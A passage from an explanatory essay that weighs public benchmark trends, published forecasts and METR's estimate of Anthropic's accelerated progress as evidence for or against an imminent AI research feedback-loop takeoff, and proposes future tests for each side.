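Ana's probability falls from 50% to about 27%. But the tests might miss a real acceleration. Wiblin points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that by July the best models had effectively reached the top of the range METR's tests could measure. If Ana thinks a strong loop had only a 40% chance of showing up, seeing no acceleration lowers her estimate from 50% to just 43%.

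The same assumptions also determine what she should conclude if she does see an acceleration:

| Chance that a strong loop would show by now | Probability of a strong loop after seeing nothing | After seeing an acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27% | 78% |
| 0.4 | 43% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, both loops are equally likely to produce a visible acceleration, so the trend tells Ana nothing either way.

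People can agree on all these numbers and still disagree about how likely a takeoff is. With the figures in the first row, seeing no acceleration would lower a 90% estimate to 77% and a 10% estimate to 4%. The numbers in the first column are invented, but readers can use published forecasts to judge which of them is reasonable.

### What the fast forecasts predicted for 2026

*AI 2027* describes AI help as a multiplier on research speed, including the time experiments take, and put it at 1.5 for early 2026. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, lists the later values as 2, 4, 100 and finally 1,000. Nearly all of the growth comes after 2026. If better methods supply two thirds of AI progress, as Greenblatt assumes, a multiplier of 1.5 would make overall progress about 1.33 times as fast.

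In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a marker to track over time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave a median forecast in which uplift minus one doubles about every five months. Subtracting one leaves only what AI adds, so an uplift of 1.3 counts as 0.3.

The table applies this rule to the research speed-up, working backwards and forwards from the figure of about 1.3 that Greenblatt's guess implied for Anthropic in April 2026. The other columns use Greenblatt's two-thirds share and an old pace of 15 ECI points a year.

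| Date | Research speed-up | Overall progress | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1.15 | 1.1 times | 16.5 |
| April 2026 | 1.3 | 1.2 times | 18 |
| September 2026 | 1.6 | 1.4 times | 21 |
| February 2027 | 2.2 | 1.8 times | 27 |
| July 2027 | 3.4 | 2.6 times | 39 |
| December 2027 | 5.8 | 4.2 times | 63 |
| May 2028 | 10.6 | 7.4 times | 111 |

The research speed-up almost doubles in the first 15 months and grows almost fivefold in the next 15. AI's contribution doubles at the same rate throughout, but at first it is small compared with people's, so the total hardly changes. The end of the table also roughly fits another forecast, which Todd reported in spring 2026. In that forecast, the project's default model put a takeoff about two years away on Kokotajlo's median settings.

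On this path, the best ECI score would have risen by about 19 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The old trend would have given a rise of 16, and the actual rise was 17. If AI help takes six months to reach released models, the predicted rise falls to between 17 and 18 points. The public data up to September were therefore hardly evidence against Kokotajlo's forecast.

Other people who take the possibility of a takeoff seriously also expected little acceleration in 2026. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Given forecasts like these, 0.7 is much too high a probability for a visible acceleration by September. A probability of 0.3 seems more reasonable, and seeing no acceleration would then lower the probability of a takeoff soon only from 50% to 47%.

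The argument is much stronger against a takeoff within months. For research to be about ten times as fast by March 2027 at the same rate of doubling, it would need to have been about five times as fast in September 2026. The ECI would then have been rising by more than 50 points a year, or more than 30 even with a six-month delay, and nothing like that appeared in the public data.

### Why an acceleration might come late

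The acceleration may be missing because automation is gradual. *The AI explosion might never happen* summarises an older forecast by Davidson, which gave a median of 2.9 years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. If AI took over research work evenly during a 2.9-year transition, it would be doing 60% of that work after about a year and a half. Researchers would then be 2.5 times as productive. Under Greenblatt's rule, that would make research only about 1.7 times as fast, so the speed-up would be modest at most during the first half of the transition.

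Others, such as Forethought, expect the runaway loop to begin only after AI can do all of AI research, when companies could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. On this view, the effect of tools that help people is weak evidence about what will happen once people are no longer needed. But Forethought also recommends watching for early signs, which suggests it expects some.

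The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses AI's progress in mathematics to argue that AI could cross such a threshold suddenly. Noahpinion quotes him as saying that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics because persistence and ideas from neighbouring fields can achieve a lot, and because researchers can check the results. But he also says that AI took "a few years" to go from worse than most people to better than the best in such fields, so observers could have watched it improve. Researchers also can't always check an AI research result easily, as with the supervision methods that failed to transfer to larger models.

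Delays could also explain why no acceleration has appeared. Holding back a finished model hides an acceleration from outsiders without postponing a takeoff. Slow training, however, would make a takeoff soon less likely, because it lengthens each cycle of the feedback loop (the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

### The acceleration inside Anthropic

Someone who always has a reason why no acceleration has appeared isn't making a prediction. If she expects the same data whether or not a takeoff is coming, she also can't treat a steeper line as evidence for one, as the last row of Ana's table shows. Each reply is useful only if it includes when or where the acceleration should appear.

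If outsiders were missing progress inside the companies, someone with access to internal data should have seen faster progress than the public did. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement published by ETV Bharat that the company began the process behind METR's report earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. METR's 1.9-fold estimate supports that expectation.

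This weakens the argument from missing acceleration, because progress at one company or more now appears to have accelerated. It also fits the fast forecasts fairly well. In Kokotajlo's forecast, as the table applies it, the research speed-up reaches the 2.1 implied by METR's result around the end of January 2027, about three months after METR finished its work. thezvi similarly describes METR's result as several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Tadepalli attributes more of the acceleration to extra compute for experiments. On that reading, AI alone would have made research only about 1.5 times as fast, slightly below Kokotajlo's forecast for October.

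METR's estimate is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

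Salvaggio adds that the redactions came shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. He says METR has close ties to the industry and that the report was commissioned. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The redactions are a better reason to doubt the report than the claim that it was commissioned.

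A cautious reader might decide that METR's finding was twice as likely with a strong loop as with a weak one. If the public data had lowered her estimate of the probability of a strong loop to 27%, METR's finding would raise it to 43%. If the data had lowered it only to 47%, the finding would raise it to 64%. These calculations treat the public and private evidence as independent, which isn't quite right because many of the same models appear in both.

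Sceptics can also adjust their expectations until no evidence would count against their view. In 2025, Lambert predicted no obvious acceleration. By March 2026, in *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), he expected at least a year of rapid progress at the frontier, partly because of coding assistants, but still no fast takeoff. He may well be right, and it was reasonable to change his mind as the tools improved. But his newer view is consistent with a year like the one METR found at Anthropic, so he needs to specify what would count against it.

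### What would count for each side

Todd's list of signs from spring 2026 shows how hard it is to choose good tests in advance. Mythos Preview completed three-hour METR tasks with 80% success, which was half the length he had projected but about three times the previous model's. The price of compute kept rising, and by July an older Nvidia chip cost 50% more to rent than in December, according to Wiblin. Anthropic's revenue had been growing at an annual rate of about 85-fold, but prices and revenue mostly reflect demand for AI.

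The public ECI will be a much better test by September 2027. If Kokotajlo is right, the best score should rise by about 30 points in the year before then, or about 22 if AI help takes six months to reach released models. If the old trend continues, it would rise by 15. A rise of 15 without long pauses in training or newly saturated tests would be strong evidence against his forecast. Sceptics would find it hard to explain a rise of 25 or more without a matching jump in compute.

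The most informative sign inside companies is whether progress keeps getting faster. If Anthropic's models are still improving at about twice the old rate in late 2027, AI help will have sped up progress without starting a loop in which it keeps accelerating. If they are improving at three or four times the old rate, sceptics will need a new explanation. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle to progress from algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, although METR had changed its mind about this several times and had little confidence in its conclusion. A similar study of OpenAI or Google would show whether Anthropic is unusual.

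Todd has also extrapolated Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude leads. According to thezvi, he projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will be nearly fully automated by the end of that year. If Claude's share stalls well short of that because people still have to choose the problems and rescue the longer projects, the case for a takeoff soon will weaken. If Claude takes over nearly all of the research and progress still doesn't speed up much, Naam's view that automation can't overcome diminishing returns will look right.

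Greenblatt wrote in the full title of his Redwood Research post on Anthropic's staff poll that he would "radically shorten" his timelines if Mythos Preview had really made staff 4 times as productive. A trial confirming a gain that large would therefore support the fast side even before any trend changed.

Naam's measure of OpenAI's research tasks would be a good test of the sceptics' view. If the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time stays near 15 minutes through 2027, fully automated research is probably far off. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running more agents in parallel mainly solves problems faster and helps much less with solving harder ones. He would have to revise his estimate of the feedback loop if companies found that a thousand agents reliably made discoveries that ten could not, however long the ten worked.
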